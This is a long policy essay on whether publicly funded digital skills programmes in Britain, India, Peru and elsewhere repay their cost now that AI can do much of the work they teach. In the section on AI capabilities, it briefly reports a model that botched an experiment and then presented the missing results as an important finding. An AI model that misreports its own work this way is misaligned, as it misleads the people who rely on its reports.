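# National digital skills programmes when AI can do the work they teach

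## What digital skills programmes are and why AI puts them in question

A digital skills programme is a publicly funded or publicly led scheme that teaches people to use, build or manage digital tools. The term covers both a library class where pensioners learn to book a doctor's appointment online and a six-month course that tries to turn a shop assistant into a junior programmer. Governments pay for the library class mostly so that people can reach services that have moved online, and for the programming course because they expect the trainee to earn more afterwards. AI has made that expectation less certain, because AI systems now write code, fill in forms and answer routine customer questions, which is much of the work in the jobs many of these courses lead to.

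Governments fund digital skills programmes because employers tend to train too little. A firm that pays to teach a worker to program may lose that worker to a competitor. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists this fear of poaching among the reasons for government support, along with school systems that lag behind what industry needs.

### The main kinds of programme

Mass digital literacy drives are for people who rarely or never use the internet. The UK government's *Plan to increase digital skills to deliver growth and opportunity for all* (2025) combined funding for charities and local authorities with pledges from companies. Google and BT pledged to train thousands of people, and Vodafone pledged to help a million through donations. Ministers wanted people to be able to do things like see a GP remotely or apply for a job online.

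Computing in schools reaches people years before they look for work. The current British scheme is TechFirst, which the UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people* announced in June 2025 with a budget of £187 million. It is now open to all secondary schools and offers pupils workshops, career talks, tech clubs, competitions between schools and an online platform called Ada Computer Science. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026) set a target of one million pupils by 2028, a year earlier than first planned, with 400,000 of them from the most disadvantaged schools. The whole budget divided by a million pupils is £187 each, and the true figure is lower because the money also pays for work outside schools, so the scheme can introduce pupils to computing but can hardly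 teach them a trade.

India went further and made AI a school subject. Pupils could take it in Class IX (at about 14) from the 2019–20 school year, three years before ChatGPT came out, and in Class XI from 2020–21, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

Job training is shorter and more closely tied to an employer. A bootcamp is an intensive course, usually six months or less, meant to lead straight to a technical job. The UK government's *Entry level jobs support AI bootcamps and tech training* (2026) announced AI bootcamps for the whole of England, starting with a pilot in the North West. The government's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026) describes a smaller scheme in a northern English town that ties training to paid work from the start, with six months of teaching linked to an apprenticeship and paid placements along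 the way. The partnership behind it is worth more than £400,000.

India's newest scheme combines a digital literacy drive with a job-training course. The National Skill Development Corporation, a body under the skills ministry, launched it on 23 August 2026 with the training company Cultus Education and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to TelecomTalk (2026), which reported from the ministry's release, 150,000 people are to learn the basics of AI and cloud computing from AWS's online material. Those who show they are ready can move on to AWS re/Start, an instructor-led course in programming, networking, security and databases. It has 10,000 places, enough for one learner in fifteen. All the training is online, so young people in smaller cities don't have to move to a metropolis. Graduates receive an AWS certificate and access to interviews with local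 employers, but no promise of a job.

Training for outsourcing hubs starts with what employers need. These hubs are countries or cities with an export industry in business process outsourcing (BPO), which means doing office work such as customer support, bookkeeping or data entry for firms elsewhere, often abroad. In the Philippines, for example, the government's technical training agency has paid for "near-hire" courses, which train applicants who narrowly failed a call centre's entry test to meet its standard.

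Personal training credits let learners choose their own courses. Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit has given every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses since 2016, and in 2024 the government added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over. Learners, rather than a ministry, then have to guess which skills will be in demand.

Large national plans combine several of these kinds of programme. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* (2026), published on 21 October, puts TechFirst, work experience, apprenticeships and entry-level hiring into a single "Skills Deal" with employers. It starts from a projection that about 800,000 digital and technology roles will need filling over the next decade in the sectors the government has chosen to back. Its ambition is for around 200,000 entry-level jobs to open over the same period, or 20,000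 a year. The plan refers to a commitment by government and employers, but the department's press release of the same day described the 20,000 as an aim and asked more employers to come forward.

### Basic, intermediate and advanced skills

The World Bank sorts digital skills into three levels. For a worker, basic skills mean sending email, handling files, using apps and asking a tool like ChatGPT simple questions. Intermediate skills mean proficiency in office and business software, including the ability to fit AI tools into a firm's routines. Advanced skills mean making or changing the technology itself, through programming, data science, cloud computing, cybersecurity or building AI models.

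Basic and intermediate digital skills are both much scarcer in poorer countries. The World Bank estimates that fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 21 percent in lower-middle-income, 38 percent in upper-middle-income and 66 percent in high-income countries. For intermediate skills, the figure is 57 percent in high-income countries and under 15 percent in lower-middle-income ones. So a basic computer course may still give a young person in a poor country a skill that few local competitors have, while the same course in Britain mostly helps people catch up with others.

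AI could make basic digital skills courses more necessary or less. The World Bank argued in 2025 that people need basic digital literacy before they can use AI tools. But its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work by text message or voice call on an ordinary phone, some of them for people who cannot read. Where such tools spread, a person could get farming or medical advice from a computer without taking a course.

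### Human capital, tasks and exposure

Economists call a person's acquired skills "human capital", a term that Gary Becker's 1964 book *Human Capital* made standard. Like a machine, a skill takes money and time to acquire, raises earnings for some years, and may eventually go out of date. A government that funds a course is investing in a skill on the trainee's behalf, and the return depends on how much the skill raises earnings and for how long.

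AI's effect on the value of a skill is easier to see at the level of tasks, the single pieces of work that make up a job. A bookkeeper types invoices into a ledger, matches payments to bills, notices that one supplier has charged twice and calls to sort it out. Software that reads invoices takes over the typing. Fast, accurate data entry is therefore a substitutable skill, meaning that its market value falls as AI improves because AI does the same task. Knowing the suppliers well enough to spot a suspicious bill may be a complementary skill, meaning that its value holds or rises as AI improves because somebody has to act on what the software produces. Once software can spot suspicious bills too, that skill also becomes substitutable.

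Researchers try to measure how AI could affect occupations by using exposure scores. Typically they list an occupation's tasks and mark those that AI could do or considerably speed up. The share of tasks marked is the occupation's exposure. A high score means that the work will change, but not necessarily that the job will disappear. The same score can describe an accountant who now serves twice as many clients and a typist who is no longer needed. Many loose claims about "jobs at risk" mistakenly treat exposure as a forecast of unemployment.

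### Counting graduates and measuring an effect

Almost every official target above is a count, such as a million pupils, 150,000 learners or 20,000 jobs. Counts are easy to publish, but it can be unclear what they include. The British government presented its 10,000 new opportunities as work experience placements, but according to EconoTimes' *UK TechFirst Partners Pledge More Than 10,000 Youth Opportunities* (2026), the total in the plan also includes learning, with no breakdown.

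Counting the trainees who find jobs doesn't measure how many found them because of the programme. If a bootcamp trains 100 people and 70 find technical jobs, some would have found such jobs anyway, because people who apply to bootcamps tend to be motivated. To measure the difference the course makes, organisers can run a randomised trial. They might recruit 200 suitable applicants for 100 places, choose who gets in by lot, and follow both groups. If 70 of those admitted and 55 of those not admitted end up in technical jobs, the placement effect (the extra share of trainees who get such a job because of the course) is 15 percentage points. At £5,000 a place, the programme has spent about £33,000 for each extra job. Dividing by all 70 graduates with technical jobs would wrongly give about £7,000.

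### What AI can do in this work at the end of 2026

AI can now do coding, the work most bootcamps teach, cheaply and mostly correctly. In September 2026 Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a web-programming framework that many bootcamps have taught. Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes and a total cost of $75, or about $1.20 a run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are still improving quickly in the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that those abilities are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model that does document processing and clerical work, including filling in online forms, updating customer records and formatting legal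 documents. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Many banks, airlines and phone companies already use chat and voice assistants to handle routine enquiries.

AI models still fall short on whole pieces of professional work. The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's tasks, from data analysis to graphic design, by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, and that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. When asked to run a small experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are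 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the employee standard.

Results for freelance work are similar but have risen faster. The Remote Labor Index, a set of real commissions in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, measures how often human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) put the best rate at 15.8 percent, up from 2.5 percent less than a year before. There have been two releases since the model that achieved this rate, Claude Fable 5.

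I suspect most employers would say these shortfalls should reassure trainees less than they first appear to. Hong and colleagues found the models stronger on clearly defined tasks, which are mostly what beginners get, and weaker where the work needs judgement. The same divide appears in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which reports that staff at METR, the evaluation group where Kinniment works, asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Its designers still have jobs, but a newcomer who could make only basic charts would have little to offer. However, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) points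 out that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

### How long a skill stays scarce

A skill raises earnings while employers want it and cannot easily get the same work done more cheaply. AI can increase the supply of a skill everywhere at once, whereas training increases it one graduate at a time. Trainees need not lose out, because firms may order far more software if it is cheaper, and hire people to specify, check and maintain it. Economists have to work out, skill by skill, whether demand grows fast enough to make up for the fall in price.

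Demand for digital skills was changing quickly even before the current AI models. Vacancies requiring advanced digital skills in high-income countries grew 40 percent between 2021 and 2022, but by 2024 they had fallen nearly to their 2021 level. The World Bank attributes the fall to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic, with generative AI as a possible further cause. If a government had opened a course in response to the 2022 shortage, its first students could easily have graduated during the slump.

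School pupils wait longest between learning a digital skill and using it at work. An Indian pupil who took the new AI subject in Class IX in 2019 would have left school in 2023 and finished a three-year degree in 2026, by which time AI could do much of what a junior programmer does. A British 14-year-old whom TechFirst reaches in 2028 will turn 18 in 2032. The Barnsley trainee waits only months but must still earn back the cost of the training. As an investment in earnings, each programme pays off only if the skill stays scarce for long enough after the course ends.

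## What a programme must achieve to repay its cost

A course repays its cost if the extra earnings it brings about, over all the years they last, are worth more than the course cost. For an average entrant the sum is:

value per entrant = p × g / (r + e) − c − f

The placement effect is p, and a placed trainee earns g more per year. The discount rate is r, and the erosion rate, e, is the share of the earnings gain that disappears each year. The course costs c per entrant, and each entrant gives up f in earnings while training. The sum covers everyone who starts, so people who drop out still add to the cost.

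Dividing the first year's gain by r + e converts a stream of yearly gains into one amount today. Suppose a trainee earns $3,000 more in the first year after a course, and this gain shrinks by 5 percent a year (e). The gain is then $2,850 in the second year and about $2,710 in the third. Later gains are also worth less today because the government could have used the money for something else in the meantime. At a discount rate (r) of 5 percent, $105 next year is worth $100 today. Adjusting each year's gain for both effects and adding up the results gives $3,000 / 0.10, or $30,000.

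The formula assumes the trainee has a long working life ahead. If the trainee retires after ten years, the same gain is worth only about $19,000. The formula also averages over trainees who do well and those who do badly. For example, if one placed trainee in ten loses the new job each year and the others keep their full gain, e is 10 percent.

### An illustrative example

Suppose people take an online course in the evenings while keeping their jobs, so f is zero. The course costs $1,400 per entrant, close to the price of the state-funded bootcamps in Chile and Peru that Freund, Novella and Rosas (2025) reviewed in *Bridging Skills and Employment* for the Inter-American Development Bank. The placement effect is 6 percent, the yearly gain is $3,000 and the discount rate is 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the placement effect is somewhat generous for job training.

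Out of 100 entrants, six get a job they would not otherwise have had. Together they earn $18,000 more in the first year, which is $180 per entrant. Whether $180 a year can repay the $1,400 cost per entrant depends mostly on how long the gain lasts.

| Case (illustrative) | p | g | e | c | Gain per entrant, in today's money | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion | 6% | $3,000 | 5% | $1,400 | $1,800 | +$400 |
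| Fast erosion | 6% | $3,000 | 25% | $1,400 | $600 | −$800 |
| Fewer openings | 4% | $3,000 | 5% | $1,400 | $1,200 | −$200 |
| Cheaper course, fast erosion | 6% | $3,000 | 20% | $700 | $720 | +$20 |

The programme breaks even when e is about 7.9 percent, meaning the gain halves in eight or nine years. If the gain halves sooner, the programme loses money.

Evaluators rarely follow trainees for that long. Freund and colleagues found only nine rigorous evaluations of advanced digital skills programmes, and most of those measured short-term effects. A good placement effect after a year therefore doesn't establish the value of e, and often doesn't establish whether the programme will repay its cost.

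Carranza and McKenzie (2023), in *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries*, conclude that the gains from a programme must often last five to ten years or more to repay its cost. For example, an apprenticeship scheme in Côte d'Ivoire cost $2,045 a person and raised average income by $16.20 a month. At a 5 percent discount rate, it repays its cost only if the gain shrinks by less than about 4.5 percent a year.

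### How fast skills lost value before generative AI

The most useful evidence on e from before ChatGPT is about American graduates. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 for the same employer, city and occupation. In computer and mathematical jobs, 47 percent of the 2019 advertisements listed at least one skill that was absent or very rare in 2007. In education and law, the share was under 20 percent. About 16 percent of the 2007 computer advertisements listed a skill that had since become obsolete, such as Adobe Flash.

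They also found, using US census surveys from 2009 to 2017, that computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers. By age 50 this premium had fallen to 33 percent, losing only about 1 percent of its value a year. The premium for people who worked in technical jobs without a technical degree fell much faster, from nearly 40 percent to 20 percent within a decade, or about 7 percent of its value a year.

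People in this second group are probably more like bootcamp graduates. At 7 percent, the illustrative programme would still make money, but only $100 per entrant, so it was a marginal investment even before AI could write code.

These conversions are rough. Pay rises with age, so a premium that shrinks as a percentage can stay fairly steady in dollars, and 7 percent may be too high. The surveys also compare people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that the return to applied technical degrees falls by more than 50 percent in the first decade. People still quote that figure, though the published results show a much gentler decline for graduates.

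Deming and Noray explain the pattern as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker's pay in year t of a career is proportional to

(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where H is what the worker learned in school, a is what the worker learns in each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Learning adds to pay and change takes some of it away. A worker in a slow-changing job such as teaching keeps most of what experience adds, while a programmer has to replace part of it every year.

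Learning on the job can also make an earnings gain last much longer than the skill that first produced it. Deming and Noray cite a 2019 study by Horton and co-authors, which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash, but programmers' wages didn't suffer because they quickly learned something else. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) repeats a popular claim that technical skills stay relevant for about two and a half years. If that were the half-life of the earnings gain, e would be about 24 percent and few programmes would repay their cost. But a course that gets someone into a job where they go on learning can raise their earnings long after its syllabus is out of date.

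Evaluations of courses show that the gains can fade quickly or slowly. Carranza and McKenzie report that a Colombian programme for young people was still raising formal employment up to a decade later. Bazzoli, De Poli and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Training Programmes for Unemployed Workers in Developed Economies*, found that courses in north-east Italy raised the share of days employed by 5 to 6 percentage points, an effect that lasted into the fourth year. In Chile, the bootcamp's effects on jobs and earnings had faded a year after the programme everywhere except the capital region. Generative AI is unlikely to explain all of this difference, since the Colombian and Chilean courses both began before ChatGPT was released.

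### How AI can change each term

When employers use AI for beginners' work, they have fewer jobs for trainees, which lowers p however good the programme is. In the example, a fall in p from 6 to 4 percent turns the surplus into a loss, even if every skill taught keeps its value.

AI may also raise e, because a trainee who gets a job this year can lose the advantage when the next model does the same task. But faster change can also help newcomers. Deming and Noray found that young workers in technical jobs had almost no extra premium over older ones in the mid-1970s. The extra premium reached 24 percent by the mid-1980s, as personal computers spread and skill requirements changed quickly, then fell to 8 percent when change slowed in the 1990s. Employers were paying for people who knew the new tools, so g and e probably rose together.

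There is some evidence that AI is changing g as well. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the occupations most and least exposed to AI. In the most exposed occupations, an extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.5 percent before ChatGPT's release and about 6.9 percent afterwards, while the return in the least exposed occupations hardly changed. An extra year of experience became more valuable for people early in their careers and less valuable for people with 25 years of experience.

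Their explanation is that AI supplies knowledge that people can write down and teach, which makes judgement gained through practice relatively scarcer. Davis draws the same distinction in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas). If they are right, g should hold up better for a course that includes real work than for one taught only in a classroom.

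The schooling result looks like a one-off markdown rather than a higher e, because most of the fall came in the first year after ChatGPT's release and it did not grow steadily after that. It also concerns years of schooling, not six-month courses. The early-career result is less certain. It is much weaker with a different measure of AI exposure, and the researchers note that employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen. If firms now hire only the strongest young applicants, those hired will earn more for their experience while others are shut out, and a higher g would come with a lower p.

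AI could help most by making courses cheaper. If AI tutors halved the example's cost to $700 and trainees did just as well, the programme would break even at an erosion rate of about 21 percent, up from 7.9 percent. Doubling g would have the same effect. But lower costs help only if people finish the course. Freund and colleagues report that completion rates for large open online courses are often in single digits. In some programmes for online freelancers, personal tutoring raised the cost to over $700 a person without a proportional improvement in completion. AI tutors might help people finish for far less money, though the reviewers found little evidence yet on who gains from them.

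Forgone earnings matter most for full-time courses. Freund and colleagues report that trainees on a full-time IT course in the Netherlands did worse in the labour market than the comparison group while they studied, but then earned about €500 a month more. AI could reduce forgone earnings by making it easier to study around a job, or by shortening the course.

### Jobs that trainees would have found anyway, and jobs they take from others

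Official counts of graduates in work don't measure p, and using them in its place can greatly overstate the gain. Suppose 46 of the 100 entrants in the example end up in the intended job, but 40 would have done so anyway. Putting 46 percent into the formula instead of 6 percent gives a gain of $13,800 per entrant, more than seven times the true figure.

A randomised trial corrects for this but can miss another problem. If there are ten vacancies and a course helps its graduates win them, the course would look successful in the trial because its graduates do better than the comparison group, even though the number of people in work stays the same.

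Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested for displacement in France. The programme gave intensive job-search counselling to young people with at least two years of higher education who had been looking for work for six months or more. The researchers randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers offered counselling, then randomly chose who got the offers within each area. This let them compare people in areas without the programme to people who missed out in areas that had it.

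After eight months, job seekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than their neighbours who were not, according to J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong. But the neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than job seekers in areas without the programme, so most of the apparent gain came from making the neighbours worse off. In the most competitive job markets, the neighbours' loss was 7.7 points. By twelve months, the gain for those offered counselling had disappeared.

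The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. In the 2012 version of the paper, Crépon and colleagues report that the 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10 percent level, and they could not show that it grew with the share of job seekers offered help. Counselling also differs from training because it helps people compete for existing vacancies, whereas a course might let a firm fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

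Results differ across other studies on how much displacement there is. Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg (2010, cited by Crépon and colleagues) found that a French training programme helped each trainee less where more people took part. But Crépon and Premand (2024), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Subsidized Dual Apprenticeships*, found that subsidised apprentices displaced few traditional ones.

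Even modest displacement would make the illustrative programme lose money. If a quarter of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other people, the true p would be 4.5 percent and the loss would be $50 per entrant at the slow erosion rate. Displacement in France was worst where jobs were scarce, so AI makes it more likely wherever it reduces the number of junior vacancies. Training for an outsourcing hub may cause less displacement within the country, since some of the jobs it brings in would otherwise have been abroad.

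### What the sum leaves out

The formula measures only trainees' earnings, so it is the wrong test for programmes with other aims. For a library class for pensioners, p and g would both be zero, and a government should judge the class by whether people can use online services afterwards.

The calculation also leaves out fairness. Carranza and McKenzie show from labour surveys that most people in developing countries find jobs through friends, relatives and direct approaches to employers, so people without connections can be shut out. They argue that giving such people a better chance may be worthwhile even if the programme creates no additional jobs. Some benefits go to the wider economy rather than to trainees, as when a pool of trained workers attracts a foreign company. A course may also make it easier to learn something else later, which is useful when nobody knows which skills will last.

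A programme can produce gains greater than its cost and still lose the treasury money. If higher taxes and lower benefit payments returned 30 percent of trainees' gains to the state, the $1,800 gain in the best case above would bring back only $540 of the $1,400 spent. Because most of the gain goes to trainees, a programme needs a much higher placement effect, or a much longer-lasting skill, to repay the treasury than to make citizens better off.

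## Digital literacy drives and computers in schools

Digital literacy drives and school computer programmes spend a small sum on each of very many people, who must go through several steps to reach better-paid work. A person has to get a device or a place on a course, use it, learn something that carries over to other devices, and then do something worthwhile with that skill, such as study, claim a benefit or apply for a better job. If half the people complete each step, about six in a hundred complete all four. That may be enough when a programme costs a few dollars per person, but it's harder to justify when each laptop costs $200.

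### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child focused on the device itself. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a sturdy "$100 laptop" for poor children in 2005, though governments paid about $200. Peru bought 902,000, more than any other country. Each laptop cost nearly half of Peru's annual spending per primary pupil at the time.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports the first large randomised trial of the programme, in 319 small rural primary schools. A lottery put 209 schools in the laptop group and 110 in the comparison group. Fifteen months later, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the comparison schools had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82 percent of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, against 26 percent in the comparison schools.

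But the pupils did no better in maths or language, with an average gain of 0.003 standard deviations. Even a gain of 0.05 would move an average pupil past only about two in every hundred classmates. Each laptop held some 200 e-books, in villages where most homes had five books or fewer, yet the children read no more than before. Computer logs showed a lot of word processing, games, music and sound recording. The laptops had no software tied to the maths or language syllabus, and teachers had no clear instructions on what to use in each lesson. Some principals kept the machines at school for fear of damage, and some parents preferred this because they thought they would have to pay for breakages.

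The laptops seemed to improve reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed by about five months' normal progress, but Cristia and colleagues (2017) called that evidence inconclusive in the final version of their paper.

Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to change how they teach. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore followed 531 other schools from the same programme, 296 with laptops and 235 without, using school records up to 2019. By then, pupils who started with laptops in primary school were old enough for university. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the final results, which rule out an average gain in second-grade scores of more than 0.05 standard deviations. The laptops had no detectable effect on whether pupils finished school or entered university. The share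 of primary pupils moving up a grade each year fell by one percentage point.

Starting in 2011, some comparison schools received laptops, which could hide a benefit. But the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in computers between the two groups was widest.

The pupils did learn to use the laptops. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, they scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on laptop skills, enough to lift an average pupil above about two-thirds of that group. The gain in skills on ordinary PCs was 0.17 standard deviations and of borderline significance, and there was no gain in internet skills. The laptops didn't run Windows and most of the schools had no internet, so much of what the pupils learned was of little use elsewhere.

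More than a third of teachers in the laptop schools reported no training on the laptops, and those schools used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than the other schools. Internet access in schools may help more than laptops. Lakdawala and co-authors (2023, cited by Cueto and colleagues) estimated gains of 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after Peruvian schools went online, although access was not assigned by lottery.

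### India's 48 million certificates

India's rural digital literacy scheme, PMGDISHA, cost far less per person. It offered one member of each eligible household 20 hours of teaching in five modules, from switching on a device to using public services and making payments online, according to a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. The news site Scroll.in reported a budget of 23.5 billion rupees for 60 million people, or about 390 rupees ($6 at the time) each. By the formula in the last section, a course at that price repays its cost if it raises trainees' earnings by an average of $1.80 a year, even when the gain shrinks by 25 percent a year. Counting the trainees' time would raise the required gain slightly.

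India's rural digital literacy scheme, PMGDISHA, ran from 2017 to March 2024, five years past its first deadline. It enrolled 73.6 million people, trained 63.9 million and certified 47.8 million, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Pradhan Mantri Gramin Digital Saksharta Abhiyan (PMGDISHA)* (2024).

Officials know much less about what those people did next. The last official evaluation, Malhotra's *PMGDISHA Impact Assessment Report* for the Indian Institute of Public Administration, relied on interviews and surveys, and its summary describes no comparison group. The training centres supplied the figures on later use, such as the finding that 74 percent of people looked up government schemes. Nearly half of the centre owners earned at least half of their income from the scheme, so they had a reason to be positive. Malhotra recommended an app to track what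 trainees did afterwards.

The ministry told parliament that almost half of the respondents said the training had helped them get a better job. The claim in Malhotra's summary is weaker: 52 percent saw the scheme as a way to find better job opportunities. As 58 percent of the trainees surveyed were students, it's hard to believe that almost half had already moved to a better job.

In March 2025, a member of parliament asked what the scheme had done for employment. In its answer, *PMGDISHA in Tamil Nadu* (2025), the ministry cited the same survey, noted that 94 percent of rural households had a phone, and concluded that the scheme had met its objectives. But people buy phones for many reasons, so phone ownership can't show what a 20-hour course achieved.

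Studies of the two earlier phases suggest that the training often went to people who needed it least. Scroll.in reported that 74 percent of trainees in the first phase came from families that already had a computer-literate member, though the scheme was meant for families without one. Officials replied that those relatives might have learned to use a computer after the course. In the second phase, a third of trainees had never gone online to look for crop prices, weather, education or jobs.

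An independent household survey gives a rough check on the total. *The Evolving Landscape of Digital Inclusion in India* (Ganguly, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which used interviews with 47,473 households between 2022 and 2024, found that only 21.9 percent of rural households had a computer-literate member. Planners expected 60 million trainees, one per household, to cover about 40 percent of rural households, so 48 million certificates should have covered about 32 percent, before counting anyone who learned elsewhere. The survey began before the scheme ended, and it may have set a stricter standard than the certificate did. Even so, many certificate holders probably could not use a computer, and fewer than one in twenty rural households owned one to practise on.

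India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has made similar findings on related schemes, though it has not published a verdict on PMGDISHA itself. Its *CAG Compliance Audit Report on Union Government* (2026) criticised the high number of inactive centres in the village service network that delivered PMGDISHA training. In a separate electronics training scheme, officials tracked trainees for three months instead of the required year.

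### Targets for skills instead of attendance

The European Union wants 80 percent of people aged 16 to 74 to have basic digital skills by 2030, which is a more useful target than a number of trainees. According to data.europa.eu, people with these skills can look things up and send messages online, make simple content, protect themselves from online risks and fix minor technical faults. The share rose from 55.6 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. On current trends, it will be about 68 percent in 2030 and won't reach the target until 2037, according to EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress* (2026).

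Lack of access cannot explain most of that gap, since 93 percent of people in the EU use the internet (Mazzantini 2026, *Europe is stepping up its technological efforts*). The share of people with at least basic digital skills differs widely between countries, from 84 percent in the Netherlands to 31.8 percent in Romania (Dumitrescu 2026, *Eurostat*).

A target like the EU's lets voters see that a policy is falling short. By contrast, the UK government aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, and it could announce success without anyone knowing whether those workers do anything differently. The EU figure doesn't show which programmes made a difference, however. To find that out, a government needs a comparison group.

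### Computing classes and later pay

Taught computing courses have a better record than giving pupils laptops. *Computer Science for All?* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024) studied public high schools in Maryland, which began offering computer science in different years. It compared pupils who had the chance to take a course with earlier pupils at the same school who did not. Taking a course made pupils 10 percentage points more likely to declare a computer science major at college and 5 points more likely to earn a degree in the subject. It also raised employment and early earnings, and Fore (2025) puts the earnings gain at about 8 percent. Black pupils, girls and pupils from poorer families gained more, but fewer of them took the classes.

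An 8 percent gain on a $30,000 starting salary would be $2,400 a year. Even if that gain shrank by 25 percent a year, it would be worth $8,000 today. A computing class usually replaces another class, so the extra cost is mostly finding and training a teacher.

The Maryland study of high school computer science is the strongest evidence in favour of school computing, but I would be careful about applying it to new programmes. Its data cover only people who work in the state, so the earnings records leave out graduates who moved away. The pupils also chose the class, whereas eight states now require computer science for graduation, according to *High school computer science impacts college majors and increases earnings* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024). Pupils with no interest in the subject may gain less. More importantly, the pupils in the study began their careers before AI could do much of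 a junior programmer's work. If their higher pay came largely through computer science degrees and programming jobs, a pupil starting the same class now may not get it.

Nor does the result carry over to lighter schemes such as Britain's TechFirst, whose budget per pupil doesn't pay for a year of lessons.

### Basic courses for people out of work

Some of the largest claims for basic digital skills come from short courses for jobseekers. FutureDotNow, a British charity, tested one in south-west England with people on the Restart Scheme, a government programme for the long-term unemployed. According to FutureDotNow's *Essential Digital Skills & AI Employability Project*, 26 percent of those on the course had found work within four months, compared with 14 percent on the standard scheme.

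A placement effect of 12 percentage points would be remarkable, since it is twice the already generous figure in the last section's worked example. But the project page gives no sample size and describes the comparison group only as people on the standard programme, without explaining how the charity formed it. If jobseekers volunteered for the course, or advisers picked those who seemed keen, some of the gap would have existed anyway. Chance alone would also produce a gap this large about one time in eight with 50 people in each group, but almost never with 200 in each.

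The course also included tutor-led workshops, one-to-one coaching and digital badges, according to FutureDotNow. Personal attention from a coach can help someone find work whatever the subject, so a cheaper national version might not achieve the same result. Allocating places by lottery and adding a third group with coaching but no digital teaching would separate the effect of the coaching from that of the digital teaching.

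An American pilot, described in *Assessing the Employment Impacts of Digital Upskilling for Low-Tech Adults* (Zuo and Jackson, 2025), had an even weaker design. It offered a free 24-hour computer course from the nonprofit Byte Back to poorer adults in Washington and Baltimore. Employment among participants nearly tripled, but people tend to join such courses when they are out of work, and some would have found jobs without one. Many were also using other employment services. After several tests, the researchers concluded that the course probably played an important part, but they can't say how large. Nearly all participants were still looking for a job afterwards, most of them for a better one.

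### Basic skills when computers understand speech

FutureDotNow argues that AI makes basic digital skills more valuable. Fewer than half of working-age adults in the UK have all the digital skills it considers essential for work, and FutureDotNow (2026) warns that this could make AI "a divider rather than a multiplier". A clerk who can move text between programs and notice when an answer looks wrong can save hours with a chatbot, while a colleague who struggles with attachments saves very little. The British government has accepted part of this argument. It has taken over the national framework of essential skills and promised to update it for AI, according to FutureDotNow's *DSIT's review of the Essential Digital Skills for Work* (2026).

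The opposite argument is that basic courses largely teach procedure, such as which button to press and how to attach a file, and that a person who can tell a computer what they want doesn't need most of it. Two of the five modules in India's course covered devices. Ganguly and colleagues found that a fifth of Indian households using digital services needed help from someone outside the home, rising to 32 percent where nobody had any schooling. A voice assistant in the local language could give much of that help at any hour, without a 20-hour course. The Peruvian results support this argument because they show that a skill may be worth little once the machine changes.

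In the same survey, however, 27.5 percent of Indian households had no internet access, and only 36 percent of working-age women used the internet, compared with 58 percent of men. People who are offline still need a phone and a connection before an assistant can help them.

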